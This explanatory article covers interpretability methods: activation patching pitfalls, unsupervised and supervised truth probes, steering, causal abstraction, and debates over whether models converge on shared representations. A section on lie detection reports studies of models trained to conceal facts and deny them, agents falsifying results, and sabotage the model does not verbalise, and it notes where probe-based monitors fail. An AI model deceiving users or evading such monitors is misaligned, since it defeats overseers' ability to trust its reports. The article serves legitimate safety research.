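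$$h_B' = h_B + (h_A\cdot v - h_B\cdot v)\,v$$

A good control is to patch from another prompt about Rome, which should leave the answer as "Rome". If the answer still changes, the swap itself is disrupting the model.

### A truth direction without labels

Researchers have put more effort into looking for a truth direction than almost any other, because it might reveal when a model says one thing and internally represents another. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find it without telling the probe which statements are true. If that worked, people could use the probe on questions they can't answer themselves.

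Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts, $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ ending in "No". It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then gives each text a probability $p$ of being true, and training minimises

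$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[p(x_i^+) - \big(1 - p(x_i^-)\big)\Big]^2 + \min\big\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\big\}^2$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second keeps the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The formula doesn't use the correct answers, and it doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues therefore scored both options and kept the better one, which makes 50% the lowest possible accuracy.

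On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In another test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This misled one model, UnifiedQA, whose own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. (Most of the other models weren't misled, so there was little to correct.)

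### Bananas and sheds

The case for CCS rested on the idea that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the question is. Take any such property $h(q)$, for instance whether the question has an even number of letters, and set $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The loss is then

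$$\big[h - (1 - (1-h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\,1-h\}^2 = 0 + 0$$

because $h$ is either 0 or 1. A probe for even numbers of letters would therefore get a perfect score. The theorem says only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to compute the property, and training may not find it, so the researchers also ran experiments.

In one experiment, researchers gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS then classified the reviews no better than chance. In many runs it instead separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed" with 100% accuracy. In other runs it did not, although only the probe's random starting values differed. PCA and clustering, two simpler methods that also use no labels, separated the prompts by the added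 word too.

Real data doesn't contain such words, so the next version was more natural. Each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probe may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the label at the end. They also tested a subtler prompt in which Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's answer, while PCA and clustering mostly predicted the correct one.

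CCS and PCA also agreed with each other more often than independent methods with those accuracies would. PCA doesn't use consistency, so the consistency formula seems to contribute little. Both methods find whichever feature stands out most once the texts are paired. On a clean dataset that feature may be truth, but the methods don't guarantee it. A probe trained with labels worked well in all these experiments.

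### The word "not"

Training a probe on labelled statements doesn't solve the problem either. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model, using true and false statements about topics such as animals and cities. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, which the training data left out, depending on the layer. Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41% when the facts were negated, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Even after Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts reached only 53% to 60%.

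A probe that had learned nothing would score about 50%, so a probe that scores well below that has learned something. These probes had learned something that correlates with truth in plain sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. They might have been detecting whether the words in a sentence belong together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do with or without "not".

CCS did worse, reaching only 50% to 57% accuracy despite a very low loss. At one layer, its average output was 0.990 for sentences without a negation and 0.012 for sentences with one, though about half of each kind were true. Subtracting the averages had not removed the signal from the word "not".

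More data can reduce the problem behind these failures but not remove it. In any set of statements that people can label with confidence, the true statements are almost the same statements that have some other property, such as being "true and commonly believed". A probe that detected one of these other properties would get about the same score as one that detected truth, but it would give wrong answers where the two differ, which is where a truth detector would be most useful.

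Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) show in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the negation failure depends partly on the layer. They trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" in Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 on, the probes classified new statements of that form almost perfectly, but between layers 4 and 10 they got negated statements almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. For arithmetic such as "37 + 15 = 52", a truth direction emerged only much later. Layer choice can't fully explain the failure, since Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers of their model, but a paper that reports a truth direction at a single layer has tested very little.

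### One truth direction or many?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile the successes and failures. They trained probes in Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but all of them barely beat chance on sycophantic lies, in which the model gives the answer the user prefers instead of its own (AUROC about 0.55). A probe trained on all the kinds of examples together worked on every kind. So a general direction exists, but training on one kind of example doesn't reliably find it.

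The geometry is easy to misread here. The ordinary cosine between two truth probes was often close to 0, even for definitions and empirical facts, where one probe scored 0.99 on the other's data. A probe's weights can differ freely along directions in which the activations hardly vary, without affecting its answers. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the cosine by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

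$$\cos_\Sigma(a,b) = \frac{a^\top\Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top\Sigma\, b}}$$

This version of the cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A preprint that argues concepts are separate because their probes are perpendicular should report this version.

### Where lie detection stands

Detecting lies is harder than detecting false statements, because a false statement is a lie only if the model represents it as false. The most careful test so far is *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. When a prompt had asked for the lies, all four of its detectors worked better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters.

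They then trained 13 models to hide something. One treats every user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses feminine endings, and its written reasoning states that the user is female. Asked directly, it replies that it has no information. The detectors did much worse on these trained lies:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
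|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe, trained on true and false completions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe, read at the model's yes or no | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The Apollo probe still ranks lies above honest answers fairly often (0.75), but the alarm threshold the researchers had set on ordinary text no longer separates them. The fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on trained lies, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

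Earlier work had already run into problems with thresholds. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who introduced the Apollo probe in 2025, reported that it caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold, and after correcting it they got 73.2%. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested AI agents working under pressure. Its probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns. Even with that 1% rate, an honest agent would set off at least one false alarm in 63% of 100-turn runs if errors were independent.

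Other recent results are more encouraging. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe built on one family of models detects deception in two others, including when the instruction to lie takes a different form. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes reading six layers detect sabotage and deception that the model doesn't put into words. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies a model that had learned to answer falsely because training rewarded it. Probes trained only on obedient, truthful answers scored near 0, meaning they got almost everything backwards, while probes trained on a mixture of truthful and deceptive contexts scored 1.000. When a model always answers truthfully, a probe can learn to detect either what is true or what the model answers, because the two always match.

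Information about truth is therefore often present, and a probe can find it if its training data includes the right kind of lie. That data doesn't exist for a model that hides something nobody has thought of. Truth probes may also be unsuitable for detecting some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can reliably mislead without saying anything false. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but could be useful as part of a wider audit.

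### Does the model use its truth direction?

A monitor can work with a direction the model doesn't use, as long as that direction keeps tracking lies when the model or the situation changes. Evidence that the model uses the direction would be a reason to expect it to keep tracking them, but so far there isn't much such evidence.

Ying and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions. They measured the gap in log-probability between the right answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth widened the gap by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 1.05. Steering along the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. The researchers suggest that a general direction may be good for monitoring even if the model doesn't use it. But they don't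 report the effect of random directions of the same length, a comparison that is essential when effects are this small.

There is another possible reason for weak steering. The best direction for *reading* a feature can differ from the direction along which the model *writes* it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call these the probe vector $b$ and the representation vector $a$. Suppose a model marks a text about cats by adding $a_{\text{cat}} = (1, 0)$ to the activation and a happy text by adding $a_{\text{happy}} = (10, 1)$. The probe vector $b_{\text{cat}} = (1, -10)$ then detects cats perfectly:

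$$b_{\text{cat}}\cdot a_{\text{cat}} = 1, \qquad b_{\text{cat}}\cdot a_{\text{happy}} = 10 - 10 = 0$$

The cosine between $a_{\text{cat}}$ and $b_{\text{cat}}$ is $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.10, so they are 84 degrees apart. The probe has to tilt this far to keep happiness from affecting its reading. Steering by adding $b_{\text{cat}}$ also lowers the reading of the matching happiness probe, $(0, 1)$, by 10, while adding $a_{\text{cat}}$ leaves that reading unchanged.

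Garg and colleagues prove that the angle can be arbitrarily close to 90 degrees for every feature at once, even when the model stores far more features than it has dimensions. This is a mathematical construction, and they don't claim that trained models look like it. They also prove a limit. If no vector is longer than $\gamma$ and the probes' errors stay below $\epsilon$, then

$$\cos(a_i, b_i) \ge \frac{1-\epsilon}{\gamma^2}$$

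so vectors with lengths near 1 have to line up. In the cat example the probe vector has a length of about 10, which is what leaves room for the wide angle.

Subtracting the average activations for two groups of texts gives the representation vector if the groups differ only in the feature of interest, while training a classifier to separate them gives something closer to the probe vector. Ying and colleagues steered with directions from classifiers, which may have weakened or obscured the effect. A team that wants to show that a model uses a feature should also steer with the difference of averages.

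### A swap that creates its own effect

Makelov and colleagues show how patching can mislead when researchers use an optimiser to search for the direction that changes the answer most when its value is swapped. This can happen even though the new value comes from a real input, which makes patching seem safer.

Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP, which expands the activation into a longer list of numbers, often four times as long, and then compresses it again. The compression has to discard many directions in the longer list. Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that it discards $x$ and passes on $y$. Prompt A gives the activation (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0). The $x$ coordinate distinguishes the prompts but has no effect on the output, while the $y$ coordinate could change the output but is 0 for both prompts.

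Now patch from A into B along the diagonal $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The values along $v$ are $1/\sqrt2$ for A and $-1/\sqrt2$ for B, so

$$h_B' = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The swap has changed the $y$ coordinate to 1, and the answer changes as if the model had read the concept from $v$. But $y$ was 0 on both real prompts, so the model wasn't using $y$ to distinguish them. The swap converted a difference in $x$ into a change in $y$.

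The example also suggests that a team can test an effect by removing the part of its direction that the next step ignores, then patching again. The effect should remain if it is real and vanish if it is illusory. In the example, patching along $x$ alone gives (1, 0), which leaves the output unchanged because the compression ignores $x$. Patching along $y$ alone also changes nothing, because the prompts have the same $y$.

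Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real language model completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". It lay in an MLP that, according to earlier work, contributed almost nothing to the task. The MLP could instead contain two directions that both carry the concept and normally cancel out. The researchers think this unlikely, because it would have to be true of nearly every MLP between two parts of the network that exchange the concept. They also found a direction for the same information in the main stream of activations between layers, and it passed further checks on how the model computes its answer. Their result is therefore a reason to distrust directions found by search without further checks, but not a reason to reject patching in general.

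### Backups and lookup tables

Ablation can fail in the opposite way. A network may contain a backup component that stays inactive until someone removes the main one. Ablating the main component then changes little, and the researchers wrongly conclude that it did nothing. Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work by McGrath and colleagues that demonstrated this in large language models. An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use the ablated direction. Measuring the later layers helps because a backup that switches on should be visible there.

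Claims that a network carries out a whole algorithm have a more basic problem. In the usual test, from a framework called causal abstraction, researchers translate activations into the algorithm's variables, change a variable, translate back and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The result depends on which translations they allow.

Suppose the claim is that a network checks whether two words match and stores the result as $z$. If the translation between activations and $z$ can be any function, it can be a lookup table. The table lists the correct $z$ for every input and, for every value of $z$, an activation that makes the rest of the network give the required answer. Because the table already contains the results of comparing the words, every change to $z$ has the predicted effect, even in a network with random weights. This works as long as different inputs have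 different activations and the network can produce both answers.

Allowing only linear translations, such as rotations, rules out most tables. It also assumes the network stores its variables linearly, which may be the point in question. A paper that uses a flexible translation should show that the same procedure fails on an untrained network.

### Fixing the prediction first

Despite these problems, interventions are better evidence than plots and probes, because an intervention can at least give a different result when the model doesn't use the pattern. The problems come mostly from how much a team is free to vary. If it can try many directions, layers, strengths and translations and report the combination that worked, a successful intervention is weak evidence that the model uses the pattern.

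The remedy is to decide beforehand which activation to change, by how much, and which answers should change or stay the same. The weekday ring allows unusually precise predictions. If a model uses it to answer "Two days from Monday is", moving the activation from Monday's place to Thursday's should produce "Saturday". If steering merely confused the model, it might name a day at random, and five such predictions in a row would then come true only about once in 16,807 attempts. A vaguer prediction, such as that the replies will sound calmer, is much more likely to come true by chance.

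A direction that an optimiser chose for its effect can mislead even when the prediction was fixed in advance. It may keep working on new prompts through the same route, which the model doesn't normally use, so the team still has to split the direction and test the parts. A difference of averages, computed before anyone has measured its effect, is less likely to mislead in this way. If it changes the answers it was predicted to change on new prompts, leaves unrelated tasks alone and has a clearly larger effect than random changes of equal size, the result is the best evidence now available that a model uses what the probe found.

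## Does the finding hold in other models and larger samples?

Mistral 7B and GPT-2 both represent the weekdays as a ring. Mistral 7B uses the ring to answer questions, but GPT-2 apparently doesn't. Many preprints still draw conclusions about language models in general from tests of one or two models on a few hundred texts.

Repeating the analysis on a second model tests whether the pattern depends on something particular to the first, such as its random starting weights or the way its tokenizer splits words. Finding the pattern again doesn't show that either model uses it, and reveals little about where it comes from. For example, counts of how often words appear together are enough to arrange the months in a circle, so the same circle should appear in practically any model trained on ordinary text.

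### Ten models can count for less than two

Most language models are transformers that learned to predict the next token from overlapping collections of web pages, and many popular ones are further-trained versions of the same few base models. If an oddity in that shared text produces a pattern in one model, it will probably produce the same pattern in others.

Suppose a team measures the same score in $m$ models, and the errors in any two of them have correlation $r$. The average score is then only as precise as an average over

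$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent models. With ten models and $r = 0.5$, that is 1.8 models. Adding more models of the same kind never raises it above $1/r$, which is 2 here. (The four embedding models in Zhao's consciousness-spectrum preprint may therefore be worth fewer than four tests.)

Architecture alone can make models look alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. Models with random weights scored 0.864 with one another, and trained models scored 0.612, so training had made the models less similar by this measure.

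### One representation of reality

The most ambitious claim about agreement between models comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on either pictures or text will converge on the same statistical model of the world. The hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real objects on a wall. In this comparison, pictures and text are like different shadows of the same world.

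"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three main reasons to expect different models to develop similar representations. Each task a model has to solve rules out some representations, so fewer remain when it has to solve many. If a best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it. Networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, which narrows the range further.

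To test the idea, we need a way to compare models whose activations have different numbers of dimensions. The usual answer is to run both models on the same $n$ items and compare how each arranges them. **Mutual $k$-nearest neighbours** counts shared neighbours. If $N_A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ items closest to item $i$ in model A, the score is

$$\text{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

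**Centered kernel alignment** (CKA) compares all the similarities at once. Subtract the average activation in each model, then make a table $K$ of the dot products between all pairs of items in model A and a table $L$ for model B. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}$$

Rotating a model's activations or multiplying them all by the same number leaves CKA unchanged.

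mKNN and CKA can give very different scores for the same two models. Suppose model A places six texts on a line at 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21, and model B places the same texts at 0, 1, 20, 21, 10 and 11. Every text has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so mKNN with $k = 1$ is 1. But CKA is only 0.25, because the second and third pairs have changed places.

Huh and colleagues mostly used mKNN with $k = 10$. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of a benchmark's tasks had more neighbours in common with each other. The researchers then ran Wikipedia images through vision models and the images' captions through language models, and compared neighbours again. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models, despite having learned only from text. The overlap was highest for CLIP, but this vision model was trained on images together with their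 captions, so its result is weaker evidence for the hypothesis.

### Why wide models look alike

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can get higher similarity scores simply because they are larger. One reason is width, the number of dimensions per activation.

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the activations of two models, with a row for each of $n$ items and a column for each of $d$ dimensions. Let all the entries be independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the models share nothing. Since $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, the numerator of CKA equals the sum of the squared entries of $X^\top Y$. Each entry is a sum of $n$ random products with mean 0 and variance 1, so its square averages $n$. There are $d^2$ entries, so the numerator averages $nd^2$.

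For the denominator we need the same sum for $X^\top X$. Its off-diagonal entries again contribute about $nd^2$. Each of the $d$ entries on the diagonal is a sum of $n$ squares, so it is close to $n$, and together their squares add about $n^2 d$. The sum for $Y^\top Y$ is the same, so

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2 + n^2d} = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

(Subtracting the averages changes $n$ to $n-1$, which hardly matters.) With 1,024 items, two models that have nothing in common score 0.5 if each has 1,024 dimensions and 0.8 if each has 4,096.

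Width also inflates the measured CKA between representations that really are similar. If the true CKA is $c$, the same arithmetic gives a measured value of about $(nc + d)/(n + d)$ for the kind of shared signal that Gröger and colleagues analyse. A true value of 0.25 would be measured as about 0.63 when $d = n$ and 0.85 when $d = 4n$. A series of ever wider models would therefore appear to converge even if their true similarity never changed.

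Real activations are less extreme because they vary much more along some directions than others. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA after someone shuffles the items of one model. It depends on the effective dimension, which is roughly

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. If both models have the same $D$, the chance score is about $D/(n+D)$. Take 2,048 dimensions, of which 10 carry half the variance and the others share the rest evenly. Then $D$ is about 40, and with 1,024 items the chance score is 0.04 instead of 0.67. So a reader can't correct a published CKA from the model's width alone. The researchers have to measure the chance score on the actual activations.

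The mutual nearest neighbours score hardly has this problem. If models A and B are unrelated, each of an item's $k$ nearest neighbours in A has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of also being one of its $k$ nearest neighbours in B. With $k = 10$ and $n = 1{,}024$ items, the chance score is 0.0098, whatever the models' widths.

### Why deep models look alike

The second problem is that the best score tends to rise with the number of layers compared. Researchers rarely know which layer of one model should match which layer of another, so they try every pair and report the best score. Comparing a 32-layer model with a 24-layer one gives 768 scores. If these were independent and normally distributed, the best would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average by chance. For two models with two layers each, the best would be only 1.0 standard deviation above it.

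Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect of luck is smaller. With 1,024 items it is also tiny. Under a formula from Shi and colleagues, debiased CKA, which subtracts the chance similarity, has a standard deviation of only 0.0014 when the items are shuffled. The more serious effect is that searching for the highest score favours layers whose chance score is already high, and a deeper model has more of those layers.

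### What disappeared after calibration

To correct both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and repeated the entire search for the best pair of layers. Each shuffle applied the same new order to every layer. They did this 500 times for each pair of models and took the 95th percentile of the best scores as a threshold $\tau$. The calibrated score is

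$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a perfect score of 1 stays 1. They applied this to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions, and measured how strongly similarity rose with the language model's ability:

| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw scores | Correlation with ability, calibrated scores |
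|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (how well one cloud of points fits the other after rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k = 10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k = 100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure, so the models do have something in common. Models still shared more neighbours as they improved, but the evidence that their *overall* arrangements also become more alike mostly disappeared. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the distances between them.

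The 204 pairs include only 12 language models, so they are far from independent observations. The models come from three families, BLOOM, LLaMA and OpenLLaMA, and OpenLLaMA is an open reproduction of LLaMA. With so few separate models, a correlation of 0.45 could reflect no real trend or a fairly strong one.

Shi and colleagues also argue that calibration can remove a real trend. Suppose a small model has a best CKA of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.1, while a large model has 0.6 and 0.4. Their calibrated scores are 0.44 and 0.33, so the large model now looks less similar. But the large model's threshold may come from a layer with an unusually high effective dimension, while its score of 0.6 comes from another layer where chance similarity is only 0.05. In the LLaMA family, calibration turned an upward trend with model size (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85), and the researchers could predict the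 drop from the features of single models. When they compared layers chosen in advance from the middle and end of the network, the trend with language-model size kept its direction after calibration.

This leaves global convergence undecided. The result for debiased CKA is also puzzling. Its scores on shuffled items average exactly 0 with very little spread, so subtracting a threshold should barely affect the measure, but its correlation with ability fell from 0.65 to −0.01.

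### From a thousand pictures to 15 million

Mutual nearest neighbours passed the calibration test, but its result depends heavily on how many items there are to choose from. For a photograph of a red car, a set of 1,024 pictures may contain only three other cars, and these will be among the nearest neighbours in both the vision model and the language model. A set of millions contains thousands of cars, so the nearest neighbours in the vision model may be cars in the same pose, while those in the language model are captions that name the same make.

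Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, added more items to the collection from which the models' neighbours could come. They compared DINOv2, a vision model that learned without labels or captions, with the language model OpenLLaMA 3B:

| Neighbours compared | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| Nearest 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

The two models shared an average of 1.35 of each item's ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 items, but only 0.08 in a collection of 15 million. The second figure is still about 12,000 times the chance level, so the remaining overlap isn't noise. But two models with the same representation would share all ten neighbours in a collection of any size.

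With a million items and $k = 10$, better language models no longer agreed noticeably more with DINOv2 than weaker ones did. When the researchers kept $k$ at 1% of the collection (10,000 neighbours out of a million), both the earlier level of agreement and the trend with ability returned.

This is why they object to the Aristotelian hypothesis. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, which is enough to show that cars are grouped with cars but gives little evidence of which cars belong together. On this reading, the "local" agreement that survived calibration is agreement about broad categories.

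Shi and colleagues reply that the score falls at least partly because the sample is larger. With 15 million items, both models have to pick out the same nearest 1 in 1.5 million instead of the nearest 1 in 100, so a small difference in how they measure distance matters much more. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because we would expect the score to fall at finer scales if models agree on coarse structure and disagree on details.

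Scores don't fall this way for every pair of models, however. Koepke and colleagues ran the same test on pairs of models that take the same kind of input. Scores for two sizes of OpenLLaMA, two sizes of DINOv2, and DINOv2 with CLIP stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. The two OpenLLaMA models come from the same project, which makes a high score more likely, but DINOv2 and CLIP were trained differently.

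To test whether short captions lower agreement between vision and language models by leaving out detail, Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write descriptions of about 500 words for a million images. The longer descriptions raised agreement overall, but it still fell as the collection grew. On ImageNet photographs, agreement stopped improving once descriptions reached 100 to 250 words. Missing detail therefore explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. Agreement also fell with collection size when the team used other vision and language models, and when they chose the best layers again at each size.

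Finally, they extended the original comparison to 55 language models. When they measured performance by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 levelled off instead of continuing to rise. When they used measures closer to predicting ordinary text, the upward trend partly continued. Huh's original trend line was a fair description of the models available in 2024 but a poor basis for predicting later ones.

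### Narrower kinds of convergence

Two papers from September 2026 defend more limited versions of the hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the earlier comparison mixed up two properties. Mutual nearest neighbours measures *which* items are related, while CKA depends on *how far apart* they are. The trend in CKA might therefore disappear even if the global structure does converge.

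They measured global structure with a minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. For 1,024 items it has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common. This score generally rose with model size, even after calibration. The researchers then required the lengths of shared links to match as well, giving each link a weight of

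$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D_A - \log \tilde D_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tilde D_A$ and $\tilde D_B$ are the link's lengths after scaling each model's distances, and $\tau$ (not the threshold above) sets how strict the test is. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.39 when $\tau = 0.1$ and for almost nothing when $\tau = 0.01$. Scores have to fall under such a rule. The more informative result is that the upward trend with model size flattened too.

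The spanning tree reflects local structure more than it appears to. It always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models were of this kind. This helps explain why the tree scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 with mutual nearest neighbours. The models share more of the other links than expected by chance, but nobody has established that the number increases with model size. The study used the same 1,024 items, so the objection about coarse categories applies here too.

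The distinction between order and distance is still useful. Shi and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, two models trained with different contrastive losses can learn the same order of distances but different distances. If one model learns the squared distance $D$, the other learns

$$2\left(1 - e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

where $t$ is a constant of the first model's loss. With $t = 0.5$, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 become 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96. The neighbours stay the same while CKA falls. This is only a possible explanation for large models, since several of the paper's predictions failed on ordinary trained networks.

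The other defence is about directions. Two maps of a city may use different coordinates and still agree on the way from the station to the museum. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, therefore compared the step from item $i$ to item $j$ in two models:

$$\cos(a_i - a_j,\; b_i - b_j)$$

They reduced the activations of 44 models to a common number of dimensions, whitened them and rotated one model's points to fit another's. They fitted the rotation on some items and measured agreement on others. The average cosine was 0.73 between language models, 0.45 between vision models and 0.31 between a vision model and a language model. When they averaged the items belonging to each concept, such as all pictures of dogs, the averages rose to 0.91, 0.73 and 0.49. Some of that rise is expected, because averaging removes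 noise from individual items.

Networks with random weights scored near zero, so this agreement comes from training. The high CKA between untrained language models is compatible with this result because a few strong directions can dominate CKA, whereas whitening gives every direction equal weight.

Limiting the fit to a rotation is important because *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) warns that agreement on small samples becomes almost trivial if researchers can match models with any linear map. With so few points, such a map can generally send one model's points exactly onto any other set, including random points, just as a probe with enough dimensions can fit arbitrary labels.

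Shang and colleagues provide good evidence that trained models share many directions. But they didn't compute CKA or mutual nearest neighbours, so their results don't show whether models still share directions where they no longer share neighbours. They also found that vision models trained with CLIP's or DINO's objective agreed more with other models than those trained to fill in missing parts of images did. When the objective was the same, the choice of training images made little difference.

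### What agreement says about reality

Researchers still disagree about how strong the evidence for convergence is. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls it "already overwhelming", though it also asks how depth, width and the type of data bias the scores. There is strong evidence that separately trained models share broad categories and many directions, but only weak evidence for the original claim that they are approaching one representation, which would also require them to match in fine detail.

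*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structures aren't enough to show that models represent reality, because the models may have picked up the same spurious correlation. Even if a hundred models agreed perfectly, they could share a popular mistake learned from the same web pages. *Convergence Without Understanding* goes further and attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data.

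For a preprint on safety or consciousness, this matters more than the dispute over metrics. A "calmness direction" that looks similar in six chat models could reflect how people write about calm, so the six results are not independent evidence of an inner state.

### A minimum standard

A paper that claims a finding is general should report at least the following. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but each requirement guards against a problem that has already misled researchers.

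| Requirement | Reasonable minimum |
|---|---|
| Variety of models | Three families from different developers, with different training data where possible; versions of one base model count once |
| Claims beyond language models | At least one model with a different architecture and one with a different training objective |
| Untrained controls | The same analysis on random-weight versions of more than one architecture |
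| Sample size against width | The score for shuffled items next to every similarity score; for ordinary CKA, about 20 times as many items as effective dimensions |
| Larger samples | A repeat with at least ten times as many items, using both a fixed number of neighbours and a fixed percentage |
| Layers | Results for every layer or pair of layers, and for one choice made in advance |
| Selection | At least 200 shuffles that repeat the whole search, and a final test on new items |

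Using twenty times as many items as the effective dimension keeps the CKA expected by chance between unrelated models just under 0.05. If the effective dimension is 40, about 800 items are enough. If the activations vary equally in all 4,096 dimensions, about 80,000 items are needed, and debiased CKA is the more practical choice.

The shuffles take little compute. Gröger and colleagues report that 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA on a single consumer graphics card. At that rate, all 768 pairs in the example above would take about 15 seconds.

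Selection is just as important when a paper doesn't compare models directly. Suppose a team looks for the calmness direction in three models and uses whichever of the 32 layers works best in each. If a useless direction has a 5% chance of passing the test at any one layer, and the layers are independent, it has an 81% chance of passing somewhere in a given model and about a 50% chance of passing in all three. Real layers are not independent, so the true figures are lower. The team can avoid this problem by settling the texts, the rule for choosing a layer and the passing score on the first model, then applying them unchanged to the others.

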